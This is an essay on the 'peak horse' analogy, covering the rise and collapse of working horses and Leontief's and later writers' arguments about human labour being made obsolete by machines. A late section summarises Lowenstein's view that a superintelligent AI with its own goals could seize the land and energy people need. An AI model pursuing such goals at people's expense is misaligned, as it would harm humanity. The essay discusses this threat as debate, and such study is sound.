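# The horse and the engine: "peak horse" as an analogy for human economic obsolescence

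## What happened to working horses, 1700 to 1960

"Peak horse" is when a country's horse population was largest. This was about 1901 for working horses in England, and between 1915 and 1920 in the United States. Horses remained important to the economy through more than a century of new machinery, then lost nearly all of their work in the decades after the internal combustion engine arrived. Around 1980, the economist Wassily Leontief compared their fate with that of human workers. Later writers have used the comparison to argue that machines could one day make human labour not worth its cost, even though it has kept its value so far.

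A working horse here means a horse or mule kept for work in farming, haulage, transport, mining or war. During the age of steam, the number of horses in Britain, most of them working horses, grew from just over a million in 1811 to more than three million in 1901, according to the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*.

### Canals and railways

England's great period of canal building began around 1750. A horse towing a barge could move about fifty times the weight it could pull in a cart. This made carriage cheaper, which increased the quantity of goods moved, and demand for horses across the country held steady or grew. Some observers had concluded that transport would soon need far fewer horses, but they were assuming a fixed quantity of goods. It is hard to establish whether the canal routes themselves ended up with more horses than before.

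The railway was a more serious threat to the horse than the canal, because a locomotive replaced the horse, while a canal only made it more productive. A leading coach owner described what the railways were doing to the coaching trade as "annihilation". In early 1830 twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, twenty-two of them regular and about seven occasional, according to the Annual Register of 1832, quoted in The Peel Web's *The benefits of railways*. Together they could carry 688 people when full. The new railway carried more than a thousand a day, took an hour and three quarters instead of four hours, and cost five shillings instead of ten for an inside seat. Four coaches remained in early 1831 and one in 1833.

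The locomotive replaced the horse on long trips between towns, but it also made horses more valuable for carrying passengers and freight from the station to the door. Economists would call it a substitute for the horse on the long trip and a complement to it on the short one. As early as 1839, George Sherman, a large coach owner, expected London's omnibuses and cabs to employ as many horses as the coaches ever had. London had 600 omnibuses that year and 1,300 in 1850. According to The Victorian Web, the city's horse population grew from 11,000 in 1800 to 200,000 in 1900.

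In some places the number of horses fell. Doncaster, a staging post for coaches, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, and property values there dropped by a quarter or more. But the railway companies also bought horses, and the price was rising. The London and South Western paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for one of the same type five years later. *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016) records that Britain's railways owned 27,826 horses in 1913 for cartage and for shunting wagons.

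Between 1851 and 1901 the number of horses in English transport quadrupled. The number on farms grew more slowly. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* lists 939,693 horses in agricultural use in Great Britain in 1871 and 1,089,418 in 1901. England's human population grew faster than its total number of horses, so the number of horses per person fell as the country became more urban. In the United States, which remained much more rural, the number of horses per person rose until 1900.

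### The tractor

Motor vehicles replaced horses in towns first. The United States had about 3.45 million horses and mules off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. These figures appear in *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), which is mainly about the slower and much larger change on farms.

The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive stationary machinery by belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops or power a machine they were towing. A farmer who bought one therefore still needed horses for much of the year. A 1915 tractor sales booklet told farmers they would always have to keep some horses for the light jobs.

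Manufacturers then removed the limitations a few at a time. The Bull of 1913 was small and easy to turn. Henry Ford's Fordson, from 1917, was the first mass-produced tractor, and in January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could cultivate between the rows, the job that had most clearly required a horse. It was also among the first tractors with a power take-off, a shaft that carries the engine's power to the implement behind. In 1932 Allis-Chalmers put rubber tyres on its new models. The tyres reduced the vibration that wore machines out, and they made the tractor useful for hauling and for reaching scattered fields. Six years later 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. Better air filters also helped. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer who had been an early buyer, recalled that without them an engine lost power and needed its valves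 repaired within a year.

A perfect substitute can replace another input at the same rate in every task. The tractor of 1910 was far from a perfect substitute for the horse, but each change in design allowed it to take over more jobs. In 1940, 53.0 per cent of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, 18.6 per cent had both, and only 4.5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. The remaining farms had neither, and many of them hired a neighbour's machine. These counts understate how far tractors had replaced horses, because large farms bought tractors first. Tractors supplied about 11 per cent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 40 per cent in 1930, 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse for anything.

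### The American count

The longest series covers horses and mules on American farms. In the table below, the figures up to 1900 are sums of the census counts in the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), and the early figures include some donkeys. The figures from 1910 on come from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007).

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) |
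|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1850 | 4.9 |
| 1860 | 7.4 |
| 1870 | 8.3 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
| 1890 | 17.5 |
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1910 | 24.0 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

Published dates for the peak vary because authors count different animals. The number of horses on farms peaked at 21.4 million in 1915, according to *1938* (2013), a reprint of a yearbook entry on horses and mules. The number of mules kept rising for another decade. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* lists 5.4 million in 1920 and 5.7 million in 1925. Olmstead and Rhode put the peak for horses and mules combined at 26.7 million in 1918, but the number of working age, three years and over, did not peak until 1923.

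When horses and mules in towns and mines are added to those on farms, the total is 27.5 million in 1910 and 27.3 million in 1920. The highest census figure on this widest count is therefore from 1910, when tractors were still rare. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), a newsletter essay critical of the analogy, describes a decline from 27.3 million in 1920 to roughly 3 million in 1960, but the first figure covers all horses and mules and the second only those on farms. The number on farms fell by 88 per cent from 1915 to 1960. The choice of series changes the date of the peak by several years but barely affects the size of the decline.

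Britain's horse population fell by a third between 1924 and 1934, from 1,875,215 to 1,246,048, according to a census reported in the Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935). American farms lost about a quarter of their horses and mules in the 1920s and about a quarter of the remainder in the 1930s.

### Fewer foals, then slaughter

In the United States, the decline of the 1920s and 1930s came mainly from breeders raising fewer foals while the existing animals grew old. Olmstead and Rhode explain the breeders' decision using the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one to the age of three. When the price falls below that cost, a farmer who wants a horse does better to buy a grown one. They call the ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. A lasting fall of 10 per cent in Dobbin's q reduced the number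 of colts relative to the total herd by roughly 7 to 9 per cent.

Breeders cut back quickly. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) as ten years earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the country's stock. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Farms still had some twenty million horses in the mid-1920s, but from then on horses accounted for only 15 to 30 per cent of new investment in farm power, except in the worst years of the Depression.

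Slaughter became important later. According to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), federally inspected plants slaughtered 18,700 of the 314,000 animals that disappeared from American farms in 1940, or 6 per cent. The number slaughtered each year peaked in 1952 at more than 357,000, and the share peaked in 1956 at 49 per cent. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Olmstead and Rhode attribute the low early figures partly to affection, since many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. Britain's farm horses seem to have fared worse. Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse* cites a 1952 report by an animal charity that 719,500 farm horses had been slaughtered since 1939.

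### When a horse is worth its keep

Between 1900 and 1950, the value of a horse's work fell relative to the cost of its upkeep, even though horses had not become weaker. Selective breeding had made farm horses heavier and stronger in the decades before the tractor. An owner keeps a working horse only while the value of its work covers its upkeep, including feed, shelter, veterinary care and the owner's time. That value depends on the horse's marginal product, the extra output from adding one more horse to the animals and machines already there. A new machine can lower the value of that extra output even if the horse is as capable as before.

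The rule also explains why comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make each unit than other producers do, even if it is worse at making everything. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up only 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10.

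Suppose a farmer has one horse, one tractor and three acres to plough each day, and can sell any spare haulage at the going rate. Ploughing all three acres takes the tractor three fifths of its day, and it can haul 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has only two to plough and can haul 30 ton-miles. By ploughing, the horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day to the farmer's haulage, twice what it could haul itself.

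In this example, with invented prices, the horse's upkeep is $1.50 a day and haulage sells for 20 cents a ton-mile. The extra 10 ton-miles bring in $2.00, so the farmer gains 50 cents a day by keeping the horse. If the price of haulage falls to 10 cents, perhaps because many other farmers have bought tractors and trucks, the same 10 ton-miles bring in $1.00 and the farmer loses 50 cents a day by keeping it. The break-even price is 15 cents. The horse's comparative advantage in ploughing is the same above and below that price. It determines which job the horse should do if the farmer keeps it, but has no bearing on whether that job covers the horse's upkeep.

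But the price of hay was also falling. In 1915 American horses and mules consumed the output of about 93 million acres of cropland. As their numbers dropped, farmers turned that land to other uses, farm output rose and crop prices fell. The real price of hay fell by about half between 1910 and 1930, and by 1925 the real price of a horse was less than half of what it had been in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode point out that the tractor thus made horses cheaper, and they think this delayed mechanisation in the South, where horse prices fell before many farmers had tractors. In the example above, an upkeep of 90 cents would have kept the horse at work even with haulage at 10 cents, but cheaper feed did not keep real horses at work.

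One suggested answer is that the other parts of upkeep did not get cheaper. Tractors lowered the price of hay but did not comparably reduce the cost of stables and veterinary care or the hours farmers spent looking after the animals. The Department of Agriculture put those hours at 792 million in 1944, or about 63 for each of the 12.6 million horses and mules then on farms. Csorba's finding that work animals lasted longest in the Southeast, where labour was relatively cheap, fits this explanation, although the region's small cotton and tobacco plots also made a tractor hard to pay for. The answer is probably incomplete. Feed was the largest single expense of keeping a horse, so the value of the horse's work must have fallen a long way before the remaining costs made the animal not worth keeping. Part of that fall came from idleness. About two thirds of the American farms that still used horses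 or mules for fieldwork in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year, though the animals needed feed and care every day.

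## Leontief's argument and its first test, 1979 to 1987

Wassily Leontief (1905–1999) was already famous when he began comparing workers with horses. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973 for input-output analysis. He had studied in Leningrad and Berlin, moved to the United States in 1931 and soon joined Harvard University, where he was still teaching four decades later (Dorfman, *Wassily Leontief's Contribution to Economics*, 1973).

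An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. An economist can use it to add up all the labour behind a purchase, including the labour of suppliers and their suppliers. In an invented example, $1,000 worth of steel takes $400 worth of coal and 8 hours of work to make, while $1,000 worth of coal takes $500 worth of steel and 20 hours. When a customer buys $1,000 of steel, the mills must make $1,250, because the mines need $250 of steel to produce the $500 of coal that the mills use. This takes 10 hours of work in the mills and 10 in the mines. For any number of industries, the calculation is x = Ax + d, where x is the output of each industry, A is the table of requirements and d is what final customers buy.

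If new machinery halves the hours needed to mine coal, the work behind the same purchase falls from 20 hours to 15. In the interview *Why Economics Needs Input-Output Analysis*, Leontief (1985) said that he had compiled his first table specifically to explain how changes in technology affected the American economy.

### Output per horse

The horse comparison seems to date from Leontief (1979), *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article in the magazine *Challenge* based on his testimony to Congress earlier that year. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines taking over work. The essay *Learning more from horse employment history* dates the comparison to 1966 but cites no source for that date, and the only work by Leontief in its notes is from 1982.

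The article uses horses to illustrate a flaw in how governments usually measure labour productivity, which is to divide output by the number of workers or hours. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tons of grain every year. With 100 horses, output per horse is 10 tons. When tractors have replaced 80 of the horses, it is 50 tons, and when one horse is left, it is 1,000 tons. By this measure the last horse is a hundred times as productive as each of the original 100, yet its owner could sell it and lose almost none of the harvest. Output per tractor falls over the same years, even as the tractors improve, because there are more of them for the same harvest.

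Leontief made the same point about telephone operators. Around 1950, connecting a million long-distance calls took several thousand operators, and by 1979 it took only a few dozen. The number of calls per operator would approach infinity as the number of operators fell to zero.

The arithmetic is correct, so rising output per worker does not prove that employers need workers as much as before. Pay depends on the marginal product of labour, which can fall while average output rises, but that does not show that it was falling. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of the research notes that productivity growth has historically led to wage growth, though a larger share of future gains could go to the owners of capital.

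Leontief used working hours as evidence that the effect of machines on workers had changed. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and schooling grew longer. Machines had reduced the need for labour, and people had taken the reduction as leisure while their pay rose. He called this voluntary technological unemployment. After the war, machines kept improving but the working week stopped shrinking, and in 1977 it was still 41.8 hours. He expected technological unemployment to become involuntary.

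### The argument of 1983

Leontief gave a fuller version in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983; chapter reposted on the website Fabius Maximus). He began by explaining why the first industrial revolution had been good for workers. Steam engines and later machines took over physical effort, but people had to control them, which required more and more mental skill. Employers competed for that skill, and real wages rose for two hundred years. In a journal article the same year, *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*, he wrote that the price mechanism had worked so well because nineteenth-century technology strengthened the role of labour.

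Leontief argued that computers were replacing mental work as engines had replaced physical work. A machine could in principle take over from any worker who followed specific instructions. He concluded that humans would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as farm horses had lost theirs to tractors. This conclusion is broader than the premise, since many people do more at work than follow instructions. His argument therefore also relied on a forecast that machines would perform more and more complex mental tasks.

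Economists commonly replied that workers who lost a job in one industry would find one in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief thought this no more certain than the idea that horses displaced from transport and farming could always have found other productive work. His comparison is logically sound, but it shows only that new work is not guaranteed, and horses had found other work after the railways came.

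Workers could keep their jobs for a time by accepting low enough pay. Leontief compared this to a farmer putting off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats. The delay would be temporary because tractors could keep improving without limit, while a horse needs a minimum amount of food and human wages can be cut only within narrow limits.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a machine can do a job for $100 a day and its cost falls by 10 per cent a year. A worker who accepts a pay cut from $100 to $80 a day stays cheaper than the machine for two years, but in the third year the machine costs only $73. If the subsistence wage, the lowest pay on which a person can live, is $50 a day, then from the seventh year the machine costs less than any wage the worker could live on.

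The history of the horse supports this part of the argument, since cheaper hay may have delayed the switch to tractors but did not stop it. But the oats argument applies only to a machine that does a worker's whole job. When a worker operates the machine, a cheaper machine can make the worker more valuable, which is how Leontief himself explained rising wages in the age of steam.

Leontief also had to explain why employment was still growing. As people become richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services, and this had been creating jobs while machines removed others. Employment figures showed only the net result. Leontief expected the shift to services to slow once they made up 60, 70 or even 90 per cent of output. Computers were meanwhile replacing people in services even faster than in the older industries, so he expected job losses to eventually exceed gains. In an April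 1983 newsletter piece, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, he gave the examples of electronic banking and of word processors replacing secretaries.

This step is the weakest because it treats services as one large category that eventually fills up, when a growing economy keeps adding new ones. The Conversable Economist similarly complains that Leontief's 1982 *Scientific American* article, "The Distribution of Work and Income", has very little on how technology creates new industries.

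Leontief made an exception for creative imagination, which he called "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines" and considered essential to art, science and business leadership. He did not expect it to provide many jobs, because only a few outstanding people can earn a living from their imagination. He expected everyone else to use theirs in private life, and he wanted schools to do more to prepare people for that.

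Later writers often say Leontief warned that humans would go "the way of horses". Those words appear in neither the reposted chapter nor the 1979 article, and are probably a paraphrase of his sentence about tractors. The wording of that sentence also varies between sources. An online bibliography quotes Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, as writing of "man's role", while the repost has "the role of humans". The comparison also spread through retellings such as Eduardo Porter's column in the *New York Times*. Commonweal quotes the column as saying that horses "hung around in the labor force".

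### Horses do not vote

Leontief did not think people would share the fate of horses. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979, because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He thought the market, left alone, would deal with unwanted workers as efficiently as it had dealt with unwanted horses. If horses had been able to join the Republicans or the Democrats, he wrote in 1983, the outcome would have been very different. The country could easily have afforded to put its 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, and he joked that Congress would have paid for it if someone had declared it necessary for national defence.

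Leontief's serious proposal had two parts. The first was to share out the remaining work through a shorter week, longer holidays, earlier retirement and more years of school. The second was to make up the lost income with money from outside the labour market, as Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance already did. Raising hourly pay instead would only make employers buy machines sooner. He also pointed to European schemes that topped up the pay of people on short hours.

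Leontief rejected the main alternatives. He said that favouring methods that used more labour would slow technical progress, and called this "Luddite medicine" after the English workers who broke knitting machines. He thought more investment would help only a little, because each new job needed more capital than the last. He estimated the cost of creating one job at $10,000 around 1959, $20,000 in 1979 and at least $50,000 by 1999. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift.

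The 1982 article used a prosperous Iowa farm to show how a good transition might look. Fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Now they worked far less and lived much better, because income from their machinery had more than replaced their lost wages. The change was painless because the same family earned both kinds of income. The Conversable Economist points out that the example omits most of the family's neighbours, who had left the land as farming's share of American workers fell from 25 or 30 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent over those fifty years. They had no share in the machinery that replaced them, and most factory and office workers were in the same position.

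Voters can use their political power to protect their incomes after their work has lost its market value, but this does not restore that value, so the economic argument still stands. Leontief also saw a possible escape if the supply of labour shrank along with demand, as the supply of horses had between the wars.

### The forecast for the year 2000

Leontief then tried to measure the effect of computers with his own method, input-output analysis. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, Leontief and Duchin (1986) modelled the American economy across 89 industries and 53 occupations, with special attention to manufacturing, offices, education and health care. They took a forecast of what final customers would buy, estimated how much labour computers and robots would save in each kind of work, and added up the labour still needed. For example, they assumed that a word processor would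 save 80 per cent of the labour of typing and that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990.

Leontief and Duchin projected that by 2000 the country would need about 8 to 12 per cent fewer workers than it would to produce the same output with unchanged technology. This is not a forecast of unemployment. If the saving built up evenly from 1980, output per worker would rise by only about half a per cent a year. The number of clerical jobs would fall slightly between 1982 and 1995, but total employment would grow by about a third. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy made a smooth transition, which was a much less alarming prospect than the comparison with horses suggested.

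Even so, a panel reviewing the research in the National Academies' *Studies of the Impact of Technological Change on Employment, Skills, and Earnings* (1987) found too little evidence for Leontief and Duchin's negative outlook. It noted that they had assumed rapid adoption of computers and based their labour-saving estimates on a few case studies.

They had also left out the effect of lower prices. In the example of coal and steel, new machinery cut the labour needed for a purchase from 20 hours to 15, but the customer still bought $1,000 worth of steel. If cheaper steel led customers to buy a third more, the total labour would return to 20 hours. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, criticised the same omission and added that the model relied on input-output tables from 1967, 1972 and 1977, but they still considered input-output analysis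 a powerful way to study employment.

The National Academies panel had evidence that this effect could be large. One study it reviewed covered five American industries between 1960 and 1980. New technology increased total employment in coal mining, iron mining and aluminium because output grew so much, but it did not do so in steel or car making. Another study looked at four occupations at Bell Canada between 1952 and 1972, when callers began dialling long-distance numbers themselves. Each unit of output needed less labour, but output grew enough for employment in those occupations to rise. Leontief's calculation about telephone operators had left out this growth in the number of calls. By 1986, however, the government was forecasting a decline in the number of operators.

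The panel's most serious objection was that only one technology, computers, advanced in the model. Since computers did little for farming, the projections had farms hiring more and more workers, after decades in which they had needed fewer. This made the forecast for individual occupations unreliable, but it is not a reason for optimism, because better farm machinery would have further reduced the labour needed for a given output. The objection that does weaken the pessimistic reading is that the model left out lower prices.

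The panel expected no massive unemployment from new technology. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already judged in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* that automation would reduce the number of manufacturing jobs but would not necessarily cause significant national unemployment in the 1980s or 1990s.

### Jobs and wages since 1982

The optimists were right about jobs. The number of Americans in work rose from about 99 million in 1982 to about 137 million in 2000. Unemployment had just passed 10 per cent when Leontief's *Scientific American* article appeared, and he saw a "chronic increase" from one business cycle to the next. The increase then stopped, and unemployment averaged 4 per cent in 2000. Since 1983 it has exceeded 10 per cent only for a few months during the 2020 pandemic.

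Median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared, but according to *Learning more from horse employment history* they are not much higher than in 1979, even though output per hour has grown a great deal. Autor and Dorn (2013) noted in *How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class* that the share of adults in work peaked in 2000 and was still four percentage points lower in 2013. A deep recession and an ageing population account for part of that drop.

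Research on automation gives Leontief some support. An MIT study described by the World Economic Forum (2020) found that until 1987 the American economy replaced jobs lost to automation with an equal number of similar opportunities, and that afterwards it did not. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) used four decades of data from several countries and found that automation reduced employment and the labour share, the fraction of income paid to workers, in the industries where it took place. Growth elsewhere made up for the lost jobs but not for the lost share of income. In 1983 Leontief had expected competition to start reducing labour's share, and he was more accurate about this than about unemployment.

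Leontief set no date for the decline of human labour, so another good year for jobs cannot disprove his argument. But employment has continued to grow even though services now make up over 70 per cent of American output, well into the range where he expected them to stop creating enough work. This counts against more than his timing, because he underestimated how much new work cheaper goods and new services would create. The record does not refute his claim that displaced workers may fail to find other work, because people could still do most of the new jobs better than the computers of the time.

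## How the analogy spread, from Clark in 2007 to the AI debate

By 2000 American employment had grown far more than Leontief's argument suggested it would. *A Farewell to Alms*, a history of the world economy by the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006), came out in 2007. In it, Clark asked why machines had not replaced unskilled people as they had replaced horses.

### Clark and the unskilled worker

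Machines took over many unskilled jobs in the nineteenth century. Threshing grain had once taken up to a quarter of all farm labour, and machines were doing it by the 1860s. Yet unskilled pay rose relative to skilled pay. Clark estimates that an unskilled couple in England earned 47 per cent of the average adult income per head in the 1770s and 57 per cent in 2004.

In 1821 David Ricardo worked out a case in which machinery causes lasting unemployment, but he assumed that wages stay fixed at subsistence. Later economists pointed out that if employers can vary the mix of workers and machines enough, an extra worker always adds something to output, so there is always some wage at which everyone can find a job. Clark found little practical comfort in this, because the wage might be tiny.

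Clark used horses as his example. He counted 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901, which is close to other figures for the whole of Britain, and fewer than two million by 1924. All of them could have stayed in work at some wage, because their marginal product was still above zero, but that wage would not have paid for their feed, let alone for breeding replacements.

Clark tells the story less carefully in the introduction to his 2006 draft. He writes that about a million horses were at work in Britain in the early nineteenth century and that most were gone a hundred years later. But by the figures in his later chapter, the number had more than tripled by 1901. The introduction leaves out the century of growth that makes the collapse surprising.

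Clark argued that people had done better than horses because they have two abilities that machines could not replace cheaply. The first is dexterity. Fast-food restaurants still needed people to cook and assemble a completely standardised product, and online grocers that built automated warehouses had failed, while those that paid people to pick goods off shelves survived. The second is reading other people's moods, which matters in selling. Most modern firms charge more for a product than it costs to make one more of it, so every extra sale is worth some effort, and a pleasant waiter or shop assistant can win it.

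His other reason was that labour stayed scarce because people in the fastest-growing economies began having fewer children. English women who lived through their childbearing years had nearly five children on average until the 1890s and fewer than two by 2000. This explanation works less well for horses, whose price fell even though American breeders cut back hard. A smaller supply of workers raises pay only if employers cannot use machines instead, so low birth rates could protect workers only while machines could not match their dexterity and social skills.

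Clark did not expect that protection to be permanent. He wrote that if computing kept getting cheaper, even these abilities might lose their value, and displaced workers would have to live on the charity of their fellow citizens.

### Two horses in conversation

"Humans Need Not Apply", a 2014 video by the YouTube educator CGP Grey, brought the analogy to a mass audience. In its best-known scene, which a commenter quotes in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Humans Need Not Apply*, two horses discuss technology in the early 1900s. One worries that cars will make horses unnecessary. The other replies that technology has so far only made their lives easier, by ending jobs such as carrying mail across the continent and charging into battle. It adds that city work is comfortable, and that if cars catch on there will be new jobs for horses nobody can yet imagine. Grey then notes that the horse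 population peaked in 1915. He says no law of economics guarantees that technology makes "more better jobs for horses", and he thinks people accept the same claim about humans only because it sounds more natural.

Grey's horse stands for almost any worker, skilled or not. Roggeveen, in *Humans need not apply*, quotes him as saying that horses are "unemployable" because they can do little work that pays for their housing and hay, which is Clark's condition in everyday words. Grey's conclusion goes much further than Clark's. According to Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry*, he predicted that "mechanical minds" would push humans out of the economy as mechanical muscles had pushed out horses. He expected this to happen neither everywhere nor at once, but soon enough to be a huge problem.

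The scene is a good reply to anyone who expects new jobs simply because they have always come before. The cheerful horse also relied on a long record, and it was wrong. But the scene doesn't show that new jobs will stop appearing for people. Grey's evidence for that was examples of machines already at work. The video's credits list warehouse robots, a robot pharmacy, self-service check-in and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. The scene also leaves out why horses had done so well in the age of steam.

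An economist at a 2017 conference on AI in Asilomar, California, pointed out that the number of horses fell only after the car, according to Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). It had risen after the stirrup, which made horses more useful, and after the railway, which replaced them on long trips. A pessimist can therefore accept that every past machine was good for workers and still think AI will do to workers what the car did to horses. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) had already used the phrase "peak horse" in discussing the standard argument that cheaper goods leave customers with more to spend, which creates work for anyone displaced. The article noted that the same reasoning would have guaranteed horses their oats, apples and grooming.

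### Owners and voters

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study technology and work at MIT, took up Leontief's question and mostly answered no. But they began by rejecting the most common argument for that answer, made by many economists, that human wants are unlimited and there will always be work in satisfying them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee replied that demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900 without helping horses.

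They put more weight on wants that only another person can satisfy. People go to plays and sports matches to see human ability, and return to a bar partly for the company. They also thought machines could not replace human labour within the next decade. No robot could then sort a bowl of coins as well as an average child, and people had far better common sense than machines and were better at coming up with useful ideas. But they were not sure these two kinds of work would be enough in the long run, and saw "a real possibility" that human labour as a whole would decline as horse labour had.

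The rest of their answer is about income from other sources. People, unlike horses, can own capital. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggested a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014, or about $36 a week. That is far too little to live on. They also acknowledged that ownership is very uneven. The richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth that year. People who own little can still vote for a larger share, or revolt if voting fails.

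Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that Leontief had missed important differences between humans and horses. This is unfair with regard to voting, because Leontief had stressed in both 1979 and 1983 that humans, unlike horses, can vote. Their position is close to his, since all three thought that human labour could lose its value and that people could use politics to avoid the consequences.

### Russell's house painters

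Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to the subject from AI safety. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that within a few decades machines would do essentially all routine physical and mental work more cheaply than people. Clark had listed truck driving among the jobs that needed human dexterity. Russell reported that by 2019 Amazon and other companies were already using self-driving trucks on American motorways, with human drivers as backup.

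Cheap machines would push wages below the poverty line for anyone who couldn't compete for the remaining highly skilled jobs. Russell compared this to what happened when mechanical transport became cheaper than a horse's upkeep and "horses became pet food". The economics is right, but most of the slaughter for pet food came late in the horses' decline.

Russell also explained how the same technology can first create jobs and then destroy them. With a paintbrush one hair wide, painting a house would take thousands of years of work, and nobody would hire a painter. A brush ten centimetres wide makes painting affordable for most homeowners, and thousands of painters find work. Rollers and spray guns lower the price again, but by then most people have nearly all the painting they want, so the number of painters starts to fall. Very few painters are left when one person can supervise a hundred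 painting robots.

Employment in this example rises and falls like the horse population, but for a partly different reason. The number of painters begins to drop because customers have no more walls to paint, whereas horses lost their work to trucks while people were moving more goods than ever. So an occupation can peak even if no machine replaces the worker outright.

Russell did not think retraining would help much. He wrote that the world might need five or ten million data scientists, while a billion or so jobs were at risk. He discussed a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult, but noted that some people see it as an admission that most of the population has nothing of economic value to offer. He expected most people to end up in work where customers want a human being, such as teaching, counselling, companionship and care.

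Such work is often badly paid. Russell argues that this is because nobody knows how to do it reliably well. An orthopaedic surgeon earns a lot because centuries of research have made surgery work, while a child minder has no comparable science to draw on. He therefore wanted to redirect education and research towards understanding the mind and what makes lives go well, and warned that this would take decades. His proposal offers an answer to Clark's problem of how much a job pays, but it does not explain where customers would get their money if most of them had lost their own routine jobs. That is presumably why basic income remains part of the discussion.

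### From lost work to survival

The historian Matthew Lowenstein extended the comparison from jobs to human survival. In a working paper he presented at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, horses stand for humanity, and humans stand for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The relationship between humans and horses lasted some 6,000 years and grew closer as human technology improved. But by about 1920 machines could do almost everything a horse could, and economic growth no longer increased the demand for horses.

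Lowenstein's argument depends on opportunity cost, or what someone gives up by using a resource for one purpose instead of another. In an interview about the paper, he said people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside huge amounts of land for their feed forever. An AI with its own goals would have similar reasons to use the resources people need, even if it bore them no ill will. He argued that neither trade with such AIs nor competition among them would likely protect people, and he called for dramatically slowing or halting the development of advanced AI.

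The historical record supports only part of Lowenstein's account. American farmers turned the land that had fed horses to other uses, but feed became cheaper as the herd shrank, so competition for land was not driving horses out. The value of horses' work had fallen faster than the price of their feed. For humans to be driven out as Lowenstein describes, AIs would also have to control the land and energy and want more of both, and the history of horses cannot show that they would.

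*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, responds to people who find the survival of horses reassuring. It argues that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and that a better artificial horse would have left even fewer. It also describes the collapse of the horse population as a "massive upsurge in death", which does not fit the United States between the wars, when most of the decline came from breeders raising fewer foals.

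### Steady progress, sudden replacement

Brynjolfsson and McAfee had expected human common sense and creativity to keep an edge over machines for at least another ten years. In the summer of 2025, as that decade ended, Jones, an early employee of the AI company Anthropic, gave a five-minute talk about how quickly AI had taken over part of his job. The published version, *Horses* (2025), uses three examples to argue that machines improve steadily but suddenly overtake whatever they replace.

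Jones says that steam engines improved by 20 per cent a decade for two hundred years, with no effect on horses for a long time, and that 90 per cent of the horses in the United States then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The claim about engines is roughly right. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, the economist Brad DeLong gives the efficiency of steam engines as 0.5 per cent around 1750, 2 per cent in 1800, 10 per cent by 1850 and 20 per cent by 1900, an average gain of about 28 per cent a decade.

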